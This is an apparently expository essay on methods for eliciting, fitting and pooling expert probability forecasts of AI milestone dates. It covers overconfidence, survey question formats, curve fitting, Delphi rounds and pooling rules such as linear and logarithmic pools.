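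The four-step format has been tested on experts answering questions from their own fields. In three studies with 21, 24 and 34 participants, epidemiologists and public health experts estimated rates of infectious disease, and ecologists and biologists estimated populations of marine invertebrates. Combining the studies, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues found that 80% intervals contained the true value 68.1% of the time. That is 11.9 percentage points too few (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3), but much better than in earlier research. In the two studies that compared the formats, the four-step version beat the three-point version by 0.61 standard deviations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true advantage could be tiny.

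The order of the questions seems to matter less than SHELF's design implies. In three online experiments, 550 people in total gave a lowest value, a highest value, a best estimate and their confidence. Some gave the best estimate first and others last. The order had no detectable effect on the width of the ranges or on the hit rates, which were between 62% and 67% after the experimenters converted the ranges to 80% intervals. Soll and Klayman likewise found that hit rates did not depend on when they asked for the median. These results count against the idea that starting with a range is enough to make people less overconfident. They don't show that a facilitator's challenges are useless, since nobody challenged the online participants.

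A better reason to use quartiles is that people have trouble judging small probabilities. O'Hagan asked course participants to imagine a taxi journey to Heathrow Airport that usually takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% sure the journey would not exceed, and others a time they were "almost sure" it would not exceed. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but it suggests that some survey respondents asked for a 90% date simply name a late one. Budescu and Du (2007) found that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. Quartiles bound the 50% interval, so an organiser who asks for them may get answers that are too cautious rather than overconfident.

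Other methods don't ask for an interval. Haran divides the whole range of possible values into bins and asks people for the probability of each. An interval calculated from those probabilities contains the truth more often than a 90% interval that people state directly. But the higher hit rate could also come from people merely spreading probability evenly over the bins, as O'Hagan's medal forecasters seem to have done, so it does not prove that they thought harder about their uncertainty. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people make a series of choices on a computer, and their range is every value those choices have not ruled out. Across four experiments, this method greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight formats that asked for estimates directly, and produced more accurate best guesses.

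Overconfidence could make the range in an AI forecast too narrow. Suppose researchers give 5 and 50 years as their 10% and 90% dates for an AI milestone, and are as overconfident as the epidemiologists and ecologists were. Their 80% intervals would then contain the truth 68% of the time. If the misses are split evenly between early and late, 5 years is really the 16% date and 50 years is the 84% date. A Weibull curve (described below) through those points reaches 10% after about 3 years and 90% after about 63.

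There are reasons not to apply this correction automatically. O'Hagan notes that experimenters may pick quantities because their values are surprising, which would make people look more overconfident than they are. But forecasts of AI milestones could be worse than the experiments suggest. Bolger and Wright (2016), in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, argue that people judge uncertainty well only in tasks where they can learn to do so. A researcher who forecasts a milestone decades away gets no feedback to learn from. A blog post, *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025), quotes the psychologist Jon Baron's view that no mathematical fix for overconfidence will work consistently, though some psychological ones might help a lot.

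Several psychology experiments have found that people are less overconfident when they judge the probability of an interval someone else has chosen than when they produce an interval for a stated probability. ESPAI's fixed-year questions resemble the chosen-interval format, because respondents give probabilities for years that the organisers picked. If the finding carries over to AI forecasts, fixed-year questions should produce flatter curves than fixed-probability questions, with more probability on both very early and very late dates.

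### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

ESPAI randomly assigns each respondent one of the two forms for the whole survey. The 2023 edition's median answers for HLMI were:

| Fixed probability | Median answer | Fixed year | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | In 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | In 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | In 40 years | 50% |

The two forms give different results at 20 years, even without fitting a curve. The typical respondent asked when HLMI would have even odds said 20 years, while the typical respondent asked for the probability of HLMI within 20 years said 30%. In the fixed-year answers, the 10% date was also 10 years away instead of 5, and the 50% date was 40 years away instead of 20. After fitting and averaging individual curves, Grace and colleagues found a similar doubling of the 50% date, from 17 years (2040) to 34 (2057). The published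 date of 2047 comes from combining the two halves with equal weight.

Doubling the time to every date makes a curve both later and flatter, since the gap between the 10% and 50% dates grows from 15 years to 30. If respondents were only expressing more uncertainty, the 10% date should have moved closer to the present. It moved further away, so ESPAI's result is mainly a delay.

The HLMI answers don't cover high probabilities, because the last fixed year is 40 years away and the median there is only 50%. Answers to ESPAI's question about when machines could replace retail salespeople reach higher probabilities, with a median fixed-year answer of 90% for 2073. Among those who received the fixed-probability form, even the respondent at the 85th percentile, who expected automation later than most, put the 90% date before 2073. The fixed-year form therefore seems to give later dates here too.

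*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a different pattern. In May 2024, the team asked 582 AI researchers when an AI system would have experiences such as seeing, or feeling pleasure and pain. On the fixed-year form, the median probabilities were 1% at the time of the survey, 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. On the fixed-probability form, the median dates were 2030 for 10%, 2050 for 50% and 2100 for 90%. A straight line between the first two of those dates gives about 18% in 2034, lower than the 25% on the fixed-year form. By 2100 the fixed-probability form gives the higher figure, 90% compared with 70%, so the fixed-year curve is flatter.

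The answers from the survey's 825 members of the US public crossed in the same way. Their fixed-year medians were 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100, while their fixed-probability medians matched the researchers' for 10% and 50% and was 2075 for 90%. When Dreksler and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, they found no significant difference between the two forms in the 50% dates. This contrasts with ESPAI's doubling, though it doesn't prove that there is no difference.

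Fixed-year questions seem to have produced later forecasts in one survey and flatter ones in the other. The flattening may be partly because the fixed-probability form had no "never" option. People who thought AI might never have experiences still had to name a year for 90%, while the fixed-year form let them give a 60% or 70% probability by 2100 and leave the rest unassigned. Dreksler and colleagues say the missing option may have made the fixed-probability forecasts earlier and less reliable.

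The habit of spreading probability evenly could also have contributed. The fixed-year form divided time into four periods: up to the survey, from then to 2034, from 2034 to 2100, and after 2100 (including never). Equal shares would give 25%, 50% and 75% at the three dates. Shifting answers towards those values would raise the 2034 answer and lower the 2100 answer, as happened, although the 1% answer for the present shows little sign of such a shift. In ESPAI, equal shares would give the same percentages at 10, 20 and 40 years. The consistent researcher in the earlier table, whose fixed-probability answers match ESPAI's medians, would give 23%, 49% and 82%. Even spreading would hardly change those numbers, so it can't explain why the actual medians were as low as 10%, 30% and 50%.

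Nobody has shown whether the fixed-year or the fixed-probability form is more accurate. Grace and colleagues say they do not know, so they weight the two equally. Experiments in which people judged given intervals favour the fixed-year form, but they used quantities that experimenters could check, and their main finding was about the width of intervals, whereas the large gap in ESPAI is between the medians. The organisers could eventually learn which form is more accurate from the survey's questions on nearer milestones, by comparing the two randomly assigned groups as the dates pass.

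After an expert has given dates for 10%, 50% and 90%, the facilitator can use the fitted curve to read off the probability at 10 or 40 years and ask in the same interview whether the expert accepts it. ESPAI gave each person only one form of the question to avoid confusion, so its results can't show whether individual researchers would contradict themselves, or which answer they would keep if they did.

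### Fitting a curve to three points

Three points do not make a full distribution, so an analyst has to fit a curve to estimate probabilities between the answers, such as at 15 years, or beyond them, such as at 80 years. Fitting also lets the analyst combine answers to different forms of the question. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. Its density, the relative likelihood of arrival at time *t*, is proportional to *t*^(*k*−1) × e^(−*t*/*θ*), where the analyst can adjust the shape *k* and the scale *θ*.

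Two parameters are enough to make the curve pass through two points, but that fixes the whole curve, including its height at the third. A gamma can therefore pass through all three answers only by luck. The same is true of any family of curves with two parameters, such as the Weibull, which is easier to work out by hand. A Weibull gives the probability of arrival by time *t* as

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*),

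where *λ* is the scale. Rearranged, this is (*t*/*λ*)^*k* = −ln(1 − *F*).

This example treats the median answers from ESPAI's fixed-probability form as one person's: 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50. The right-hand side is 0.105 at 5 years and 2.303 at 50 years. Dividing the 50-year equation by the 5-year equation removes *λ* and leaves 10^*k* = 21.85, so *k* is 1.34. Substituting *k* into either equation gives a scale *λ* of 26.8 years. At 20 years the curve reaches 49%, almost exactly the stated 50%. A gamma curve through the same outer points gives about 51.5%, which is also close.

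A lognormal curve, for which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, cannot pass through all three points. Its median is always the geometric mean of the 10% and 90% waiting times, which here is √(5 × 50), or 15.8 years. A lognormal curve that matches those two points therefore reaches 60% by year 20, rather than 50%.

The Weibull fits well here because of these particular answers. If the respondent had put the 50% date at 10 years and kept the other two, the curve through the outer points would be the same. It would give 23% at 10 years instead of 50%, and the analyst would have to choose a compromise curve that misses at least one answer.

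Which answer the curve misses depends on how the analyst measures error. The original ESPAI method chose the gamma distribution that minimized the sum of squared differences between stated and fitted probabilities. In the AI Impacts reanalysis, Tom Adamczewski found that when the fit was poor, this method often matched two answers well and missed the third badly, and the third was always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

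Squared error treats that as a miss of ten percentage points, no worse than fitting 60% where somebody said 50%. Adamczewski prefers log loss. For a stated probability *p* and a fitted probability *q*, it equals

−[*p* ln *q* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*)].

The loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*, and it grows quickly when the curve gives almost no probability to something the respondent thought could happen. If the respondent said 90% and the curve gives 99.98%, the loss rises by about 0.53, more than 25 times the 0.02 added when the respondent said 50% and the curve gives 59.98%. When Adamczewski refitted the gammas with log loss, the outer answers were no longer ignored.

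Adamczewski also tried curves of his own that pass exactly through all three points. They interpolate smoothly between the answers, and the analyst can give them upper or lower limits. He has not published the full mathematics, but the curves he fitted to the ESPAI answers are public. He also could not get the generalised gamma, a standard family with three parameters, to match every set of three answers, though he has no proof that it can't.

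None of these changes made much difference to the combined forecast. Squared error produced extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, but most of the other curves were acceptable, and the errors were largely in the tails. If the fitted curves for 15% of respondents were each ten points too high in some year, the average across all respondents would be only 1.5 points too high, and errors in the opposite direction would reduce that further. Adamczewski writes that he still does not fully understand why the effect is so small, but he recommends the exact curves because there is no good reason to override what respondents said.

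The choice of curve matters more to anyone who uses a single expert's forecast or needs dates beyond those the expert gave. The Weibull in the example has quartiles of about 11 and 34 years. A lognormal with the same quartiles has nearly the same median, 19 years instead of 20, but it reaches 95% after 80 years rather than 61. An organiser who wants to publish a 95% date would do better to ask the expert for one more date, because with only these quartiles the result depends on the curve by 19 years.

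### Adding a probability of "never"

The curves described so far all approach 100%, so they assume that the milestone will arrive. Some respondents do not believe it will. In ESPAI's fixed-probability form, the mean answer for the 90% date was about 457,000 years for HLMI and over a million for FAOL. A few enormous answers must have produced these means, and they may have been some respondents' way of writing "never".

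It is cleaner to ask for the probability of "never" directly. If that probability is *n*, the full curve is

*F*(*t*) = (1 − *n*) × *G*(*t*),

where *G* is an ordinary curve, such as a Weibull, for the date of arrival if the milestone does arrive. The full curve levels off at 1 − *n*. When respondents' answers already allow for "never", the analyst divides each stated probability by 1 − *n*, fits *G* to the results, and multiplies the whole curve by 1 − *n* afterwards.

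ESPAI's fixed-year medians show how much this can matter. A Weibull through 10% at 10 years and 50% at 40 years reaches 91% after a century. Now suppose the respondent also gives a 20% chance of "never". The stated 10% and 50% become 12.5% and 62.5% of the cases in which HLMI arrives. A Weibull through those points, multiplied by 0.8, passes through the same two answers but reaches only 78% after a century and levels off at 80%. The answers for 10 and 40 years cannot distinguish between these two opinions. (Both curves give 24% at 20 years, below the stated 30%, so a careful analyst would use a more flexible curve for *G*.)

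Fixed-probability answers can also leave it unclear whether the dates allow for "never". If somebody puts the 90% date at 50 years and the chance of "never" at 10%, no probability remains for any date after 50 years. The person may believe that, but more likely assumed the milestone would arrive when giving the dates. In that case the three dates belong to *G*, like LEAP's conditional dates. An interviewer can ask which was meant, but a web survey's instructions have to state whether the dates should allow for "never".

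The median answer to the "never" question can also hide a lot of disagreement. In the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, AI researchers' median probability that AI systems will never have subjective experience was 10%, but the mean was 29%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. As with LEAP's two answers, the analyst should combine each person's *n* with that person's curve.

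## Running Delphi rounds

A curve fitted to one researcher's answers reflects only what that researcher knew and thought of at the time. Delphi rounds let the researcher revise those answers after hearing from the rest of the panel.

### From the first round to the last

Suppose a panel of five researchers, smaller than most, forecasts the date of a milestone. In the first round, each privately gives 10%, 50% and 90% dates, a probability that the milestone never happens, and a few sentences of reasons. Their 50% dates are 2030, 2034, 2040, 2055 and 2080. Because the answers are private, the panelists can't anchor on each other's, and the organisers have a record of what they believed before they influenced each other. The reasons give the other panelists more to judge than a date alone. They also expose misreadings of the question. For example, someone might give a late date because robot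 hands are hard to build, when the milestone covers only desk work.

The organisers then send everyone a summary of the answers and the arguments for early and late dates, without names. The median answer is 2040, the middle half of the answers fall between 2034 and 2055, and the full range is 2030 to 2080. Perhaps the panelist who answered 2030 expects larger models to keep improving at the present rate, and the one who answered 2080 expects developers to run short of training data.

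Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, lists three faults of ordinary meetings that Delphi should avoid. The people who talk most sway the group, although there is "very little correlation between pressure of speech and knowledge". Much of the talk, which Dalkey calls noise, serves the interests of individuals or factions and has little to do with the problem. People also conform under group pressure, as the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown in experiments. Anonymity separates an argument from the status of the person who makes it, and the organisers edit out noise. The panel's answer is a median, so the panel can produce one without anyone giving in.

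Editing the panelists' comments also gives the organisers a lot of influence. If they spend a page on the case for 2030 and a line on the case for 2080, they implicitly argue for the earlier date. They can guard against this by sending panelists the original comments with the summary. They can also include a histogram of the estimates, because a median can hide a split. If three panelists say 2030 and three say 2080, the median is 2055, and panelists who revise towards it are adopting a date closer to one that no one has defended.

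In the second round, panelists see their own earlier answers beside the summary and may change them. The organisers ask for reasons from anyone who changes an answer, and from anyone who stays outside the middle half of the panel's answers, since those people may know something the rest don't. A third round repeats this process, with the new arguments added to what panelists see.

The organisers should choose a stopping rule before the first answers arrive. Otherwise they could stop as soon as they like the median, or keep sending questionnaires until dissenters stop defending their answers. The simplest rule is a fixed number of rounds. Another is to stop when the answers are stable, for example when the panel's median and quartiles have each moved by less than two years since the previous round. Requiring agreement before stopping works badly for dates, because panelists who are split between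 2030 and 2080 may never agree, and a planner needs to know about the split.

### Who talks, and who decides

Some methods keep the private first estimate but let experts talk before making the second. This lets them ask each other what they mean, which is slow and awkward through a written summary.

| Method | Exchange after the first private estimates | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classic Delphi | Unsigned written summary of numbers and reasons | Median, or another statistic, of the last round |
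| ExpertLens | Statistical summary and anonymous online discussion | Statistic of the repeated answers |
| IDEA | Open discussion with a facilitator | Average of new private estimates |
| SHELF | Open discussion with a facilitator | One curve that the group agrees on |

ExpertLens is RAND's online variant of Delphi. As Khodyakov describes it, participants receive the group's statistics and their own first answers, discuss them anonymously on a moderated message board at times that suit them, and then answer the same questions again.

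The Australian ecologist Mark Burgman and his colleagues developed the IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts usually answer the four-step questions (lowest, highest, best guess, confidence), see each other's answers and discuss them. The facilitator clears up differences of meaning and draws out counterarguments, but the experts don't have to agree. Each expert then makes a second estimate in private, and the organisers average these second estimates.

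In SHELF, the experts also start with private judgments and then discuss them, but they must agree on a single distribution. O'Hagan asks them to imagine a rational, impartial observer who has heard the whole discussion, and to agree on what that observer would believe. The experts can therefore keep their own opinions while accepting that an outsider would give some weight to the views they disagree with.

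Suppose the discussion reveals that two of the five researchers, the 2030 and 2034 panelists, rely on the same chart of past progress. An IDEA average still counts them as two out of five unless they revise their answers. A SHELF group can decide that an impartial observer would count the chart once. But the group's judgment may also follow whoever argued best, and if the facilitator misses this, there are no private second estimates to check it against. For a milestone date, there is a strong case for collecting those estimates even in a SHELF workshop, so that readers can see how far the agreed curve departs from what the experts privately believe.

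### Evidence on accuracy

Further Delphi rounds are worth running only if they produce a more accurate estimate than the first-round median, which takes much less work to obtain. That median is already fairly good. Dalkey points out that it is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, because if the truth lies above the median, every answer below the median is further away.

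In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey ran ten experiments at RAND with UCLA students. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 almanac-type questions. The groups' estimates got worse more often than better after face-to-face discussion, but improved more often than not after anonymous feedback.

Dalkey measured a group's error as the absolute value of ln(median/true answer), so a median of twice the true value counts as the same error as a median of half of it (0.69). On this measure, the average error in the first round rose linearly with the spread of the answers. Organisers of a Delphi should therefore judge the likely error from the first-round spread, before feedback narrows it.

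The experiments also suggest why rounds helped. How far people moved between the first and second rounds depended on how far their first answer was from the group median and from the truth. If people with poor answers move more than people with good ones, the median shifts towards the truth. This can easily happen with almanac questions, because a student who half remembers the right figure has reason to keep their answer. Researchers forecasting an AI milestone have no known date to remember. Some may understand the obstacles better than others, but they can't be as sure as that student, so rounds may improve their forecasts less, or not at all.

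Gene Rowe and George Wright collected the later experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Some compared Delphi groups with statistical groups, in which the experimenters simply combined members' separate answers. Delphi groups were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. If the methods were equally good, a result at least as lopsided as 12 to 2 would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, but one at least as lopsided as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time. These odds treat every study as equally informative, which is generous, since many used students and simplified versions of the method. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi is better than other structured procedures.

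The type of feedback organisers give seems to matter. Rowe and Wright (1996) saw structured exchange as a remedy for "process loss", the damage that poor communication does to a group's judgment. They compared people who simply answered again, people who saw the group's statistics and people who saw other members' reasons. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but only their changes tended to be improvements. In an experiment by Best (1974), a group that received reasons as well as the median and range was more accurate than one that received only the numbers, though on just one of two questions. The evidence is thin, but it favours giving experts reasons over giving them only statistics, even though the latter is easier and more common.

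Sackman, who worked at RAND, was Delphi's harshest critic. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), he examined about 150 studies, concluded that the method was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and urged institutions, companies and governments to stop using it. He objected to vague questions, snap judgments on complex issues and unsystematic selection of experts, whose answers often matched those of lay people. He called the resulting agreement "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He admitted that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were invalid.

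In the experiments covered by the 1999 review, Delphi was usually more accurate than an average of separate answers on questions that experimenters could check, which counters part of this criticism. The experiments don't resolve the problems of vague questions or badly chosen panels, or show that Delphi works over decades. According to *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), there seems to be only one study of its long-term accuracy. Sackman's preferred replacement, a rigorous questionnaire given to a properly drawn sample, resembles ESPAI, which has its own problems with wording and non-response.

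### Agreement without new information

In his 1968 paper on group prediction, Dalkey reported that the spread of answers usually narrows with every round. The five researchers' range can halve in several ways, and only one of the three below involves anyone learning something, although organisers like to report such narrowing as progress.

| What happens in round two | 50% dates | Median | Mean | Range |
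|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First round) | 2030, 2034, 2040, 2055, 2080 | 2040 | 2048 | 50 years |
| Everyone moves halfway to the median | 2035, 2037, 2040, 2047.5, 2060 | 2040 | 2044 | 25 years |
| The 2080 panelist drops out | 2030, 2034, 2040, 2055 | 2037 | 2040 | 25 years |
| The 2080 panelist corrects a misreading | 2030, 2034, 2040, 2050, 2055 | 2040 | 2042 | 25 years |

When everyone moves halfway to the median, the panel's median stays the same because everyone remains on the same side of it. But the mean becomes four years earlier, because the latest answer had the furthest to move. A reader could mistake this for growing optimism, even though nobody has learned anything new about AI.

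The effect on accuracy depends on when the milestone arrives. If it arrives in 2045, the average panelist's error will have fallen from 15 years to 8, although the panel's median is off by five years in both rounds. If it arrives in 2070, the average error is about 26 years in both rounds, and the panel's range, which used to include 2070, now stops at 2060.

A panelist who respects the others can treat their dates as evidence that they know something, and moving towards the median may improve her forecast. But the organisers already had all five dates after the first round. The second round shared information among the panelists without adding any, so a forecast made from the narrower answers should not be more confident than one made from the originals.

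To find out whether arguments caused a revision, the organisers can ask everyone who changed their forecast which argument or fact prompted the change. In the misreading example, the one panelist who moved can say exactly why. If all five move and can say only that the group seemed to think otherwise, they were probably following the median. People can invent reasons afterwards, so it also helps to check related forecasts. Someone who has accepted an argument that training data is scarce should also give later dates for other milestones that need more data, and should expect slower progress next year.

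The direction of a revision also helps show whether a panelist was responding to an argument or to the median. A good argument can move people away from the median or past it. If the 2040 panelist moves to 2036 after reading the case for early dates, the panel's median moves too, and the pull of the old median can't explain that shift.

An experiment would give firmer evidence. On a large panel, the organisers could randomly assign people to see only the statistics, only the arguments, or neither before answering again. The group that sees neither is needed because people may change their minds just from thinking about a question twice. If the spread of answers narrows equally in the other two groups, but only the group that sees arguments changes its median or cites new facts, then the arguments have an effect that the statistics don't. A panel of fifteen would be too small to divide this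 way.

Dropout needs a separate check because it can change the panel's results even when no panelist changes their answer. People with unusual opinions may be the most likely to leave, since organisers repeatedly ask them to justify their answers. In the table, one departure narrows the range as much as panelists moving toward the median does, and it also makes the median three years earlier. Organisers can detect this effect by comparing the first-round answers of those who left with those of the people who stayed. They should also report how opinion changed among those who answered every round; in the example, the four who remain show no change.

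### Delphi studies of AI

Few Delphi studies have been about the future of AI. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Alon and colleagues that covers 13 of them from 2014 to 2024. By comparison, Sackman could already count hundreds of Delphi studies on all subjects in 1974. Some recent work does not use an expert panel. For example, *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) uses text from language models in place of experts' comments.

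Ross Gruetzemacher and his colleagues have used surveys to forecast milestone dates and Delphi to set research priorities. In 2018 they surveyed conference attendees once, without giving feedback. The median respondent saw a 50% chance that within 25 years AI could do 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and within 50 years 99% of them. They later ran a Delphi for a 2020 research agenda that is also called *Forecasting AI Progress*. Fifteen of the 32 invited specialists in economics, technological forecasting or AI forecasting took part. They first proposed questions and methods for AI forecasters to work on, then rated the importance and feasibility of each, so the Delphi produced no milestone dates to check.

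The largest exercise to forecast AI dates in rounds was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives its AI results. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some in AI and others in fields such as nuclear and biological risk. They first forecast alone, then worked in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's forecasts and reasoning.

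The tournament resembled a Delphi in its private first answers and repeated revision, but its teams debated directly. The institute gave prizes for good written reasons and used reciprocal scoring on long-run questions, which pays people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Reciprocal scoring makes it possible to reward effort decades before the outcome is known, but it also gives participants a financial reason to guess the consensus, a pressure that Delphi's designers had tried to reduce.

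One question was when a single "advanced AI" system would pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions expertly in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play.

| Group | Forecasters | 5% date | 50% date | 95% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 32–34 | 2035 | 2060 | 2120 |
| All experts | 23–24 | 2029 | 2046 | 2097 |
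| AI experts only | 9 | 2029 | 2046 | 2100 |

Each date is a group median, so the wide intervals reflect the uncertainty of a typical forecaster. The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and should not be read as current opinion.

After four months of argument, the superforecasters and AI experts were 14 years apart. The standard deviation of the superforecasters' 50% dates fell by 38%, while that of the AI experts' dates rose by 35%. Both groups went through the same stages, so the process doesn't always narrow opinion. But there were only nine AI experts, so one person could have produced a rise that large. If eight of them agreed on a date and the ninth moved from 30 years away from that date to 40, the standard deviation would rise by a third.

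In the teams' written summaries, those who expected early dates pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add data and computing power. Others replied that this gave too much weight to the last few years, that training data might run out, or that the last part of the problem might be the hardest. Some argued that war could speed progress by causing arms races, and others that it could cause delay. More debate in 2022 could hardly have settled most of these points, because they concerned events that had not happened yet.

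The deliberation also did not make people consistent. In a survey after the tournament, with no rewards or teamwork, about 26% of superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years, a deadline only two years later. Among experts, the figures were 36% and 61%. The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's nearer-term questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

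Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland ran a more conventional Delphi. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports three rounds with 272 experts from 37 countries in September, October and November 2025. The experts judged how much harm each of 24 risks would do by 2030 rather than forecasting dates. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If governments and companies took no further measures, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. The highest was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities.

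The format may have raised these figures. Spreading probability evenly across five levels, a habit O'Hagan warns about in the roulette method, would put 20% on "catastrophic". The experts were not just doing that, since their figure for dangerous capabilities dropped to 12% when they assumed practical, cost-effective precautions. Still, the same habit could distort a Delphi on milestone dates that used five time periods, and feedback would not reveal it if all the experts shared it.

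Between rounds, the panelists received histograms, the original comments without names, and summaries of those comments. The survey form already contained their previous answers, which saved them time, but an unchanged answer may come from someone who reconsidered and kept it or from someone who skipped the question. Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) finished all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues also asked who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for it, on scales from 1 to 5. They counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers lay within one point of the median and more than 60% lay exactly on it. Among the vulnerability ratings, 81% of those with a median of 5 met this test, compared with 14% of those with a median of 3. They conclude that the experts agreed most at the extremes, but part of the difference comes from the scale. A median of 5 requires about half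 the panel to have chosen 5, which is close to the 60% threshold, while the median can be 3 even if only a small minority chose 3.

The study set no consensus threshold for the probabilities of harm and reported the averaged distributions. This approach is better for milestone dates than requiring consensus. After three rounds, the panelists still differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, and a consensus rule would have hidden this or forced them into further rounds.

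## Pooling the distributions

After the last round, the organisers have a distribution for each panelist but usually need to publish one for the whole panel. Saeri and colleagues averaged their experts' probabilities, which is the most common method. Other formulas can give very different results, even for a panel of two.

Suppose two experts each describe the waiting time for a milestone with a lognormal curve, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 40. They are equally confident, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm of the waiting time. The early expert's 10% and 90% dates are then about 5 and 19 years away, and the late expert's are about 21 and 76, so their 80% intervals do not overlap.

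### The pooling rules

The linear pool averages the experts' probabilities at each date:

*F*(*t*) = *w*₁*F*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*F*₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙ*F*ₙ(*t*).

Here *F*₁(*t*) is the first expert's probability that the milestone arrives within *t* years, *w*₁ is that expert's weight, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the pooled probability of arrival within 10 years is the average of the early expert's 50% and the late expert's 0.3%, or about 25%. The organisers would get the same curve by tossing a coin to pick an expert and then believing that expert completely. The rule therefore suits a panel whose members hold rival theories.

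Quantile averaging takes the date that each expert gives for the same probability, and averages the dates:

*T*(*p*) = *w*₁*T*₁(*p*) + *w*₂*T*₂(*p*) + … + *w*ₙ*T*ₙ(*p*).

If two experts give 10 and 40 years as their 50% dates, quantile averaging gives 25 years. Organisers who think of waiting times in multiples may prefer to average the logarithms of the dates, which gives 20 years. The linear pool does not require this choice, because each expert's probability for the milestone arriving by a given date is the same however time is measured. Quantile averaging treats the experts as if they were all describing the same curve with small errors in its position that cancel when averaged.

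The logarithmic pool multiplies the experts' densities:

*f*(*t*) ∝ *f*₁(*t*)^*w*₁ × *f*₂(*t*)^*w*₂ × … × *f*ₙ(*t*)^*w*ₙ.

The analyst then rescales the result to total 100%. The rule favours dates that all the experts find plausible. If even one expert gives a period zero probability, so does the pooled distribution.

For a yes-or-no question, such as whether the milestone will arrive within 10 years, the logarithmic pool becomes the geometric mean of odds:

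*F*/(1 − *F*) = [*F*₁/(1 − *F*₁)]^*w*₁ × … × [*F*ₙ/(1 − *F*ₙ)]^*w*ₙ.

The early expert's odds for year 10 are 1 and the late expert's are about 0.0028. The square root of their product is 0.053, which corresponds to a probability of 5%. Analysts often apply this formula separately at each date, which gives a different curve from multiplying the densities.

| Rule, with equal weights | Chance by year 10 | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
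|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 25% | 6.6 years | 20 years | 61 years |
| Quantile averaging, in years | 3% | 13.2 years | 25 years | 47 years |
| Quantile averaging, in log time | 8% | 10.5 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| Logarithmic pool of densities | 8% | 10.5 years | 20 years | 38 years |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5% | 11.8 years | 20 years | 34 years |

(The two middle curves are identical here only because the experts are equally uncertain.)

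Four of the five pooling rules give a median of 20 years, so a report that gave only the median would hide nearly all the difference between them. A ministry deciding whether to prepare for the milestone arriving within the next decade would see a one-in-four chance under one rule and a one-in-thirty chance under another.

The narrower curves also put a lot of probability where neither expert does. Each expert gives about a 19% chance that the milestone arrives between 15 and 27 years from now. The linear pool gives the same 19%, but quantile averaging in log time gives 44%. The higher figure would make sense if the experts had made opposite errors about the same thing, but not if one believes present methods are enough and the other believes they will fail, since neither belief implies a date in the middle.

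The logarithmic pool has the advantage that experts' curves can be updated on later evidence before or after pooling, with the same result. If the milestone has not arrived after 10 years, the organisers can update the pooled curve, or ask the experts to update their own curves and pool those. The logarithmic pool gives a 45% chance of arrival in the following 10 years either way. With the linear pool, updating the pooled curve gives 33%, while pooling the updated curves with equal weights gives 46%. The results differ because updating the linear pool also changes the weights. The early expert gave half of the probability to years that have now passed, so that expert's weight falls to a third. If the experts represent rival theories, this change is sensible, and resetting the weights to equal would be a mistake.

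### The median curve

The organisers can also take the median of the experts' probabilities at each date. Suppose a third expert, as sure as the other two, joins the panel with a median of 15 years. The three curves never cross, so the median curve is the third expert's, which gives a 21% chance of the milestone by year 10. The median curve would stay the same if the late expert's median moved from 40 years to 400.

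With an odd number of experts whose curves rise steadily, the median of the probabilities and the median of the dates give the same curve. The median probability for a year is at least 50% exactly when most of the experts reach 50% by that year, and likewise for any other percentage. With an even number, the two curves can differ because the median is usually taken as the midpoint of the two middle answers. For the original two experts, the midpoint of the probabilities is the linear pool and the midpoint of the dates is the quantile average. On a panel of hundreds, the difference will usually be small.

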